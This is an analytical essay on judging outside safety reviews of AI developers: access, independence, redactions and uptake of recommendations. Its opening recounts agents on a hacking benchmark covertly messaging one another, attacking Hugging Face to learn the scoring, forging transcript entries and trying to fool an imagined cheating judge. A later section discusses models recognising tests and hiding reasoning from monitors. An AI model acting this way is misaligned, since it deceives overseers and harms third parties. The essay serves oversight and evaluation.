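In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent tries to break into software through a specified flaw. An estimated 30 to 40% of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but some found a way to leave messages where others could read them and used it to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

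METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the work of two METR employees and one from Redwood Research. They agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions about what the agents did and why. They did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done anything worse, or whether OpenAI's planned repairs would work. The investigation was planned to take two days, although METR had acknowledged in July that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

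During the investigators' first visit, at the end of July, OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, followed by about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI provided the full record of messages late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

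During the second visit, in early August, the investigators checked how complete their evidence was. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in their collection. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then assembled a much fuller set with a simple search similar to one the investigators had proposed.

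They worked through this set on a third visit in mid-August, which brought the total to six days and about 1,300 transcripts. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board.

The extra material changed the investigators' understanding of what had happened. Until the third visit, they had thought "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of some joint project. It was an agent's name, and an agent using it had given hundreds of assignments to the others. The investigators also learned only on this visit that some agents had managed to falsify parts of their own transcripts. They found falsified entries in about 7% of the collection. All of these were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries they had missed.

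Three people had six days to review 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, which was too much for them to read. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol and checked what they could by hand. The assistants produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The assistants also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts, and may have made those agents look more honest or more impressive than they were. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR says it cannot rule out that the model lied in its analysis, though it noticed no case of this.

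These problems don't justify dismissing the report, since METR says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI help. But some of its findings deserve more confidence than others. The number of messages comes from a record that the investigators could count in several ways. The account of the agents' motives is less certain, because the finding that 97 of 100 agents joined the attack partly to learn about the scoring comes from labels that the AI assistants applied and the investigators had no time to inspect in detail.

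The investigators were also open about their drafting. After feedback from OpenAI they edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone as well as correcting it. They write that they were aware a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future accidents, and that this affected their judgement about what to write and how to handle redactions. They stand by their substantive claims. A sensible reader would take the findings at face value and give less weight to the warm remarks about OpenAI's cooperation. (How much control a developer should have over such a text is a question about independence, which the next section takes up.)

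### When the model knows it is a test

A clean result is weaker evidence if the model could detect that it was being tested, because it may behave worse when it isn't. Similarly, an inspector who watched drivers only from a marked police car would learn little about how they usually drive.

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if the model may have recognised the test. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a test would reveal the tendency 80% of the time if the model didn't know it was being tested. A harmless model always passes. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10% to about 2%. But suppose a dangerous model has a 50% chance of recognising the test, and behaves well when it does. The test then catches it only 40% of the time, and a pass leaves about a 6% chance of danger. If a dangerous model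 recognises the test 95% of the time, a pass only lowers the chance to 9.6%, so the reviewers have learned almost nothing.

Apollo Research raised this worry about the low rates of deception that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed in tests, as Charnock and colleagues note. In the Hugging Face incident, agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that an automated judge would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI had never set up such a judge, but the agents went to great lengths to fool it. They were trying to pass a test rather than hide from people, but their behavior shows that models can guess how someone will assess them and act on that guess.

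METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had told METR about it. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehave much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

Good behaviour in a test doesn't settle whether a model is safe, because a careful deceiver would behave well too. Reviewers need evidence that would look different in a deceiver and in a well-behaved model. They can vary the details that give a test away and see whether behaviour changes, or look inside the model for signs that it has recognised the test. They can also study records of its ordinary work, when it had no particular reason to expect a test. Most of this needs deeper access than testers usually get before a release, and METR says that conventional pre-release testing can't settle the question.

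A failed test is still informative, because a model that misbehaves when it suspects it is being tested is unlikely to behave better when it thinks it is unobserved. Mallen also told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals beyond the immediate task. But reviewers who find no problems should report how often the model appeared to recognise the tests and what they did about it.

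### A checklist for reading a report

- Which version of the model did the reviewers test, with which safeguards on, and did they confirm that it was the version people use?
- Could they only ask it questions, or could they also retrain it and look inside?
- How many people worked on the review, for how many working days, and what did they leave out for lack of time?
- Who selected the documents or transcripts, and what share of the relevant material did the reviewers see?
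- Which statements rest on the developer's word?
- How much of the analysis did AI systems do, and how much of that did a person check?
- Would another reasonable way of scoring change the main result?
- If the reviewers found nothing, what reason is there to think they would have found a problem, for example because they had caught a flaw that someone planted?
- Does the conclusion cover only what they tested, or does it extend to the whole company or to later models?

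## How free was the reviewer to report what it found?

Reviewers who have seen plenty of evidence may still be unable to publish what they learned from it. Almost every outside review is described as independent, but independence has several parts, and a reader can check most of them against the contract or the published terms:

- Who chose the reviewer, and could the developer reject individual members of the team?
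- Who pays for the work?
- What other business do the two organisations share, or hope to share?
- Who decides what the review covers?
- Which employees may the reviewers speak to, and on what conditions?
- Who can edit the report or remove material from it?
- What can the developer do to the reviewer after an unfavourable report?

A reviewer can be financially independent of a developer and still depend on it for access. Transluce, for example, takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI decides which models and documents Transluce sees.

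### Promises and negotiations

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the heads of two developers made promises about outside reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said reviewers should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September, and OpenAI soon added that assessors should have "editorial independence". Access alone doesn't give reviewers the freedom to publish, since an employee can see a great deal and publish almost none of it.

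That month the evaluators published their own minimum conditions in a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. At the end of the month President Trump and several AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that made independent evaluation one of four safety measures. It didn't specify how to carry out the evaluations, so developers and evaluators had to negotiate the terms privately.

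Two people familiar with those negotiations told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, one of them said, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on. Anthropic said this account did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but with new firms it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them while the reviewers learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

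The sources were anonymous, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of what they said. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control. Anthropic reasonably worries that newcomers may misunderstand what they see, but it could correct their mistakes through a right to comment. A right of approval also lets it block a correct report.

Both companies worried that embedded staff might take trade secrets to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. But people speak less freely in front of a colleague, and there are too few good evaluators for each to serve only one company.

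Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information developers guard most closely can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk. For example, a new model design might be commercially valuable and also make the model's reasoning harder for people to monitor. Removing the design from a report would protect a real trade secret, but it would also keep an important safety fact from the public.

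### Who chose the reviewers, and what else connects them

Both companies chose their own reviewers. Anthropic's first choice for an embedded evaluator was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Faculty and is also a business partner of Accenture, so a harsh report could put at risk both Faculty's fee and Accenture's other dealings with Anthropic, which may be worth much more. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust what they report. Faculty does have a reason to protect that trust, because a firm known for flattering its clients would struggle to sell evaluations. But experiments in other industries have found that how auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report, so it would be unwise to rely on reputation alone. It would help to know how much Accenture earns through the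 partnership, and whether anyone responsible for that income has influence over the evaluators' pay or promotion.

The four reviewers OpenAI chose have different ties to the company. METR and Transluce work unpaid, although OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and lends it equipment and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are sensible grounds for rejecting someone, but readers should still ask whether OpenAI rejected anyone and why. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, includes protocols on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off periods".

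Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier joint research with OpenAI that tested OpenAI's methods for preventing scheming. Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages models to undermine human control. The earlier work gives Apollo relevant experience, but it may also make it harder for Apollo to conclude that methods it knows well have failed. The joint research provides some evidence against this worry, because it produced unwelcome results. It found that as training progressed, models could increasingly favor what the automated grader preferred over what users had asked for.

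Goodfire has the closest commercial connection. According to the blog thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests Goodfire values its independence, though a future sale remains possible. The blog also says the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

### The terms compared

The table covers the two Anthropic arrangements and the four that OpenAI announced on 16 November. "Subversion" is Apollo's term for a model working against the methods meant to align or control it or its successors. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

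| Programme | Length | Scope | Access | Staff contact | Publication | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Faculty | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Anthropic pays |
| Anthropic and METR | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | "Employee-like": hardware, offices, internal tools and systems | Staff should share information, except on listed subjects such as model architectures | Anthropic says evaluators it already knows decide what to publish | None, under METR's general policy |
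| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Four months, six people | Subversion in training, tests and internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential material; Apollo can explain the effect | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI and METR | Not disclosed | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run; a second review, of monitoring, not yet settled | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Not disclosed | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential material | None, under METR's general policy |
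| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests and many transcripts | Researchers who can provide context | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models | None |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | Not disclosed | Monitoring training runs and correcting faults | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not disclosed | Goodfire will publish findings; OpenAI can redact confidential material | Not disclosed |

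The row for Faculty is nearly empty because Anthropic named the firm before settling the terms. When it announced the choice in September, Anthropic said it was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report, so the announcement gave the public very little to judge the arrangement by.

### Is this "employee-like access"?

Many safety researchers said that OpenAI's November terms fell short of Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She also said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. If someone outside the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before having a substantive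 conversation, so a worried engineer who isn't on the list couldn't discuss concerns with Apollo in any depth without the company learning of the approach.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) raises similar objections and adds that OpenAI gave each assessor different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI says in a footnote that METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR's October proposal, a broad survey of misalignment. METR had written that outside researchers should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. The blog thezvi objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which may be the most important criticism of the scope.

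OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen for their importance to current safety claims.

The critics are right about the access. Transluce states that its pilot is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. It is less clear whether the pilots are a first step towards the promise or a retreat from it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a more complete assessment in early 2027. According to OpenAI's announcement, it will last about eight weeks and include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI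 Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo's scope had narrowed by early December. It quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". That would be a serious setback for a review meant to cover training, testing and internal use, but EconoTimes is a minor outlet, and Apollo's own reports will be better evidence.

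OpenAI also has a good argument for not giving outsiders exactly the same access as employees. An employee usually works for one developer at a time, while an evaluator may move on to a rival within months. Anthropic faces the same problem but described a different solution in October. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic told its employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it considered especially likely to leak.

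Anthropic's rule lets staff share anything that isn't on a list of exceptions, while OpenAI's terms let reviewers see only what the company has approved. This matters because reviewers can't request a document they don't know exists, but an employee who is free to talk might mention it. Transluce has promised to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which can partly make up for the restriction. Nobody outside Anthropic can yet say how well its more generous rule works in practice.

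### What the developer can remove

A developer has the most control when it has the right to approve the whole text. In a note on its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve its post because METR had received sensitive information. A security team could have checked the post for secrets, but a communications team also has to consider the company's image. The published post still reported the model's frequent cheating, but readers cannot know whether the review kept out other embarrassing findings.

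The summer test of OpenAI's monitoring system had different restrictions. The two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, worked under escort on devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the researchers could not independently disclose those redactions. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement, earlier in October, that its standard practice lets evaluators disclose major redactions. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future.

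The November terms are better in this respect. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes a similar rule for information that OpenAI withholds during the review. OpenAI may withhold data if sharing it is technically infeasible or a security risk, or to protect intellectual property, but not merely because the data might make the company look bad.

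A rule about motives is difficult to enforce because a single redaction can have two motives. If Apollo found that OpenAI's monitors miss a certain kind of misbehaviour, publishing the details might help someone exploit the gap, and it would also embarrass OpenAI. The company could honestly cite security as its reason for redacting them. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is probably more useful, since nobody has to prove OpenAI's motive. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of the pilot.

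The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is different because it applies whatever the results are. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but it can publish only what it learns about released ones. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks may arise while a developer uses a model internally, often long before release. If Transluce finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in an internal model, it can tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report. The public version will have to omit that finding, so a lack of findings about internal models there doesn't mean that Transluce found no problems.

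### Attestation

Apollo's agreement also restricts what it can publish from conversations with staff. Either OpenAI must formally confirm the information, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo must be able to establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

The confirmation rule matters most where Apollo has the least access. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo's team that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in August. If the team has the system's logs and finds a gap that week, it can publish that finding without asking OpenAI to confirm it. If the logs are outside the agreed scope, the team has to ask. If OpenAI declines to confirm the gap, Apollo could report that it could not reach a conclusion about monitoring in August because OpenAI would not confirm something an employee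 had said.

There are reasonable arguments for such a rule, since employees can be wrong or know only part of a story, and a company should have a chance to correct them before the public takes their remarks as fact. But a right to reply would also give the company that chance. Under Apollo's agreement, a true and important statement can go unpublished because OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo lacks the documents to prove it.

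Readers can tell from a refusal that Apollo considered the information important enough to ask for confirmation, and they can see which conclusion is weaker as a result. But the information wasn't necessarily damaging. OpenAI may have refused because the employee was mistaken or because the answer would have revealed a trade secret.

How much a refusal should worry the reader depends on how often OpenAI refuses to confirm harmless statements. Suppose a reader thinks that 30% of the statements Apollo submits would reveal a safety problem, and that OpenAI refuses to confirm 80% of those. If it refuses only 20% of the others, a refusal raises the chance of a problem from 30% to 63%. If it refuses half of the others, the chance rises only to 41%. And if it refuses 80% of all requests, the refusal tells the reader nothing about whether there is a problem. (These percentages are invented.)

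Reviewers could publish how many confirmations they requested, how many the developer gave, and which questions the refusals affected. One refusal in forty requests would be a reason to look closely at the affected question, while thirty would mean that the conversations with staff had contributed little to the published report. Publishing these numbers would also give the developer a reason to confirm harmless statements, so that readers don't assume the worst.

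The count cannot include what employees never told the reviewers.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was negotiating with outside assessors, it fired three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for the outside investigators. The reason for the dismissals is disputed.

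OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the three described in their open letter. They said the company had not fired them for raising safety concerns and had never fired anyone for that. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the internal designs of its models to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and saw that some of them had set their messages to that person to disappear.

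The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes Balesni, who called the firing "pretextual" and said he had never shared the company's intellectual property. He says OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much with outside safety organisations. Korbak says the company told him he had used "unsanctioned channels". In their open letter, the three asked OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. They also warned that their dismissal was discouraging former colleagues from speaking. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations.

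The public evidence does not settle who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with hiding a leak, but many people use them for ordinary privacy. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers have an interest in being believed. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that most people outside OpenAI who commented on the case believed the researchers. That shows how little they trusted the company, but it is poor evidence of what happened.

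The dismissals may affect later reviews even if OpenAI's account is correct. An employee who isn't sure what counts as sensitive now has a strong reason to tell an assessor less than the rules allow. Written guidance on what staff may share would help, particularly if it protected those who followed it in good faith. An evaluator of the embedded programmes should ask whether employees received such guidance and how many declined to talk to the reviewers.

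All three researchers later criticized the November agreements. Balesni recalled watching outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why they had to when Altman had already promised employee-like access. He says nobody had a good answer. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. The three may well resent OpenAI, but the published terms support their view that the access is much narrower than an employee's.

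### After an unfavourable report

A developer can influence a report without censoring it, because it can decline to invite the reviewer back. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence and was a US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators have very privileged access and know, "whether explicitly or implicitly", that they give something up in return. Concern about future invitations also influenced how METR and Redwood drafted their Hugging Face report.

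So far, the best-known critical reviews have not ended the reviewers' work with the developers. METR criticized Anthropic's February risk report, and in October Anthropic gave METR the broadest access in the table. After the dismissals, Balesni feared that OpenAI would use them as an excuse to cut METR off. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR the following month, although its scope was narrower than METR wanted. These cases are encouraging, but METR is prominent, and dropping it would attract attention. A developer could drop a small consulting firm without anyone noticing, and a confidentiality agreement might keep the firm from complaining.

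Transluce's terms give it some protection. It can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. But the committee belongs to the board of OpenAI's own foundation, so neither route leads to an outside authority. Transluce could also lose the second assessment, planned for 2027, because the two sides have stated an intention but have not finalized the details. OpenAI could reduce this pressure on Transluce by committing to the second assessment before it sees the first report.

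## Did the developer act on the findings?

Even when a reviewer is free to publish its findings, the developer decides which recommendations to follow, and the public often learns what the developer did only from the developer. A few reviews can be checked because the reviewer later compared its recommendations with what the developer did.

### How to keep count

An evaluator can start by listing every recommendation in the review and recording for each one:

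- how serious the reviewers considered the problem when they reported it
- whether the developer accepted, partly accepted or refused the recommendation, and why
- what proof there is that the developer finished the work
- whether the developer had made or planned the change before the review

Proof that a developer acted on a finding must be something another person could inspect, such as a repeated test or the revised text of a procedure. A statement that the developer has "strengthened its processes" isn't enough. The date of each change matters too, because a developer can list work it had scheduled before the review among its responses. A change made after the review may still have had another cause, but readers can use the dates to identify the most obvious false claims.

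The evaluator can use this list to calculate *uptake*, the share of recommendations that the developer carried out in full or in part. Uptake is easy to compare but often misleading.

Suppose reviewers examine a developer's argument that its new model is little help to hackers, and they make ten recommendations. Nine ask for small fixes such as clearer definitions, labelled charts and the dates of tests. The tenth asks the developer to repeat the main test with the tools a real attacker would use. The developer makes the nine small fixes in an afternoon, which gives it an uptake of 90%, but refuses to repeat the test because that would take three weeks.

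Suppose the reviewers thought each small fix had a 1% chance of changing the conclusion, and the repeated test a 40% chance. The nine fixes together would then be worth less than a quarter as much as the test the developer refused to repeat. A rival that only repeated the test would have responded much better, even though its uptake would be only 10%.

Weighting the recommendations by severity helps, provided the reviewers set the weights before they see the developer's replies. But a high score may still mean only that the reviewers asked for very little. Reviewers who expect funders to judge them on uptake have a reason to recommend what the developer was going to do anyway, and a developer can restrict what they may recommend. Some refusals are correct, since outsiders can misunderstand what they see. So it makes sense to read the refusals, and the reasons for them, before looking at the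 percentage of recommendations adopted.

### The gpt-oss review

OpenAI and one of its reviewers each published an account of what OpenAI did with the reviewers' findings on the gpt-oss models. METR, SecureBio and an outside expert, Daniel Kang, reviewed OpenAI's retraining experiments before the models' release in August 2025. They read a draft paper and details of the training data, and questioned the researchers for an hour.

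OpenAI limited what METR could recommend. According to METR, a recommendation had to be relevant to catastrophic risk, concern either new tests or better ways of bringing out the model's dangerous abilities, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model. Any count of the recommendations OpenAI adopted therefore covers only requests that were fairly easy to carry out.

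METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as high-urgency. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test in which the model must work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the experts' scores on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so a mistake in that test could have decided whether OpenAI classed a model as "High" risk.

| METR's high-urgency request | What OpenAI did | METR's judgement |
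|---|---|---|
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are robust | Fixed faults that had inflated scores and reran all the models | Implemented |
| Retrain the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA | Added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors | Implemented |
| Show how biology and cyber scores rise with more attempts | Published this for one test | Implemented |
| State what computing power, skill and data the attacker has | Defined the attacker in its paper | Implemented |
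| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version trained not to refuse | Implemented |
| Set out and justify the criteria for "High" | Explained its use of ProtocolQA but published no clear criteria | Partly addressed |

The share of recommendations that OpenAI adopted depends on which count one uses. In its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that it acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations (50%), including 9 of the 12 marked high-urgency (75%). METR writes that the card shows OpenAI adopting 9 of METR's 17 recommendations (53%), but METR's own table adds up to 8 (47%). For METR's high-urgency requests alone, uptake was 83%.

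The counts don't fit together either. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, the other reviewers made five. But METR marked only six of its own as high-urgency, which leaves six of the twelve high-urgency recommendations for the others, one more than they made in total. OpenAI and METR must have grouped or labelled some of the recommendations differently. This shows why an evaluator needs the list itself as well as the totals, though there is nothing sinister about the mismatch.

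OpenAI published its reasons for refusing three recommendations, all high-urgency. These probably came from reviewers other than METR, because METR says OpenAI at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent requests.

One recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it reflects real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same safety signal. That decision seems right. METR wanted ProtocolQA strengthened, so OpenAI could hardly have satisfied everyone. Another recommendation was to compare open and closed models while scoring every refusal as zero. OpenAI replied that the comparison would reveal little because closed models already answered most of the harmless stand-in questions.

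The remaining refusal is less convincing. A reviewer had asked OpenAI to let the model try every test several times and keep its best answer. OpenAI said it had partly done this elsewhere and expected little gain from repeating all the tests. That may be true, but the experiment would have measured the gain.

The card gives no reasons for the other eight refusals, though METR says OpenAI explained to it why it had declined some of METR's.

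The biggest disagreement is about the criteria for "High". OpenAI lists them among the things it clarified, while METR counts the request as only partly met. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risk, but did not tell METR what they were or how it had chosen and registered them. OpenAI's main conclusion was that the retrained model stayed below "High", and an outsider can't check that without knowing where "High" begins. METR accepts that fixed public thresholds are awkward when new tests keep appearing. As a compromise, it suggests developers share their current thresholds with reviewers before each round of testing.

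METR checked whether OpenAI had acted on its findings mainly by reading OpenAI's published paper. When discussing the criteria, METR's account originally mentioned differences between that paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI asked METR to remove the mention because it considers drafts confidential, and METR did so. The public therefore lost a before-and-after comparison on the request that OpenAI and METR disagreed about.

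### Anthropic's risk reports, one after another

METR published five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, so a later review can show whether Anthropic followed earlier advice. METR agreed in every review that the catastrophic risk was low or very low, so readers can learn little from the verdicts about whether Anthropic did.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was the first report and a practice run. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own against human wishes. METR agreed and found the evidence strong enough overall. Its main objection was that a model might act on bad motives without writing them in its chain of thought, where Anthropic would look for them.

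Anthropic made many of its changes before either its report or METR's review came out. An early version of the review contained 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version has 3 and 9. Some of those 12 were new, so Anthropic had dealt with more than 11 of the original 23. But it dealt with some of them by explaining things to METR, which didn't help readers of the report.

The most useful correction concerned how Anthropic had trained the models. Rewarding or penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to leave out incriminating reasoning. METR asked whether Anthropic had done this, and Anthropic first answered that any such training was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

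The second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), appeared in March and covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, this time with more reservations. It was uncertain whether the model was incapable of hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests. It also said it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

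Anthropic revised the report after seeing a draft of METR's review, and METR then dropped two significant and six minor issues. METR recommends that people read its review of the unrevised report. That is good advice for judging Anthropic's own work, but anyone judging whether Anthropic acted on the findings needs to read both versions.

Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to show the limits of the model's abilities. It reported that none of them thought improved tools could turn the model into a replacement for a junior researcher within three months. Three had originally said this was likely, and two that it was already possible. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up, and METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them. In its review of the pilot, METR had asked for proper tests of the upper limit of a model's abilities.

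Several other requests also came up more than once. The table follows some of them as far as Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August.

| METR's request in October 2025 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Avoid training pressure on the chain of thought | Anthropic suggested steps in this direction for future models |
| Develop tests that put an upper limit on a model's abilities | The Opus 4.6 report relied mainly on the staff survey, and METR asked again |
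| Test whether models can tell a test from real use | METR asked in March for an investigation of this and its effects; the August report lists the problem among its limitations |
| Predict models' performance in advance | METR found few testable predictions in the Opus 4.6 report; Anthropic's revision resolved one related complaint |
| Check monitoring against known incidents or deliberately flawed models | The August report has a section on evaluations of automated monitoring |

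Anthropic can include a section on a subject without having done what METR wanted. For example, an evaluator should look for measurements as well as discussion before counting the request about recognising tests as adopted.

A later report can also be worse than an earlier one. According to METR, the pilot report's conclusion depended on no other major AI developer using a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. The Opus 4.6 report left this condition out, and METR asked Anthropic to restore it.

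### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

The May 2026 review found the case on automated research in Anthropic's February report inadequate. METR still accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

Anthropic's argument again relied on a staff survey. METR objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and its earlier research had shown that people are poor at judging such things. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research well before automating it completely. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of its own tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field of research since its release.

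The quality of the evidence matters even if one accepts the conclusion. Part of METR's evidence came from watching what happened after the release, so it could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model. And if employees tend to answer "no" whatever a model can do, the survey would also have reassured Anthropic about a dangerous model. A company that relies on such evidence has no reason to expect a warning when a later model is dangerous.

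METR's findings gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw Opus 4.6, but good reason to change its method before judging a stronger model. Someone who heard only that METR "agreed with Anthropic" would assume nothing needed fixing.

METR recommended a larger survey with better framing and finer answer options, along with other evidence that might give earlier warning. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR took them into account in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. METR still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This isn't surprising, since correcting a miscounted answer in the report would not make the survey any larger.

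### The August report and its two reviews

In its next report, published in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", according to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic was also less sure of its "low" rating for automated research, according to the post, because its best tests had become too easy for the models.

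METR reviewed the two subjects separately. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions after Anthropic commented. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, summarizes the verdict in a heading as METR questioning the method but affirming that the risk was low.

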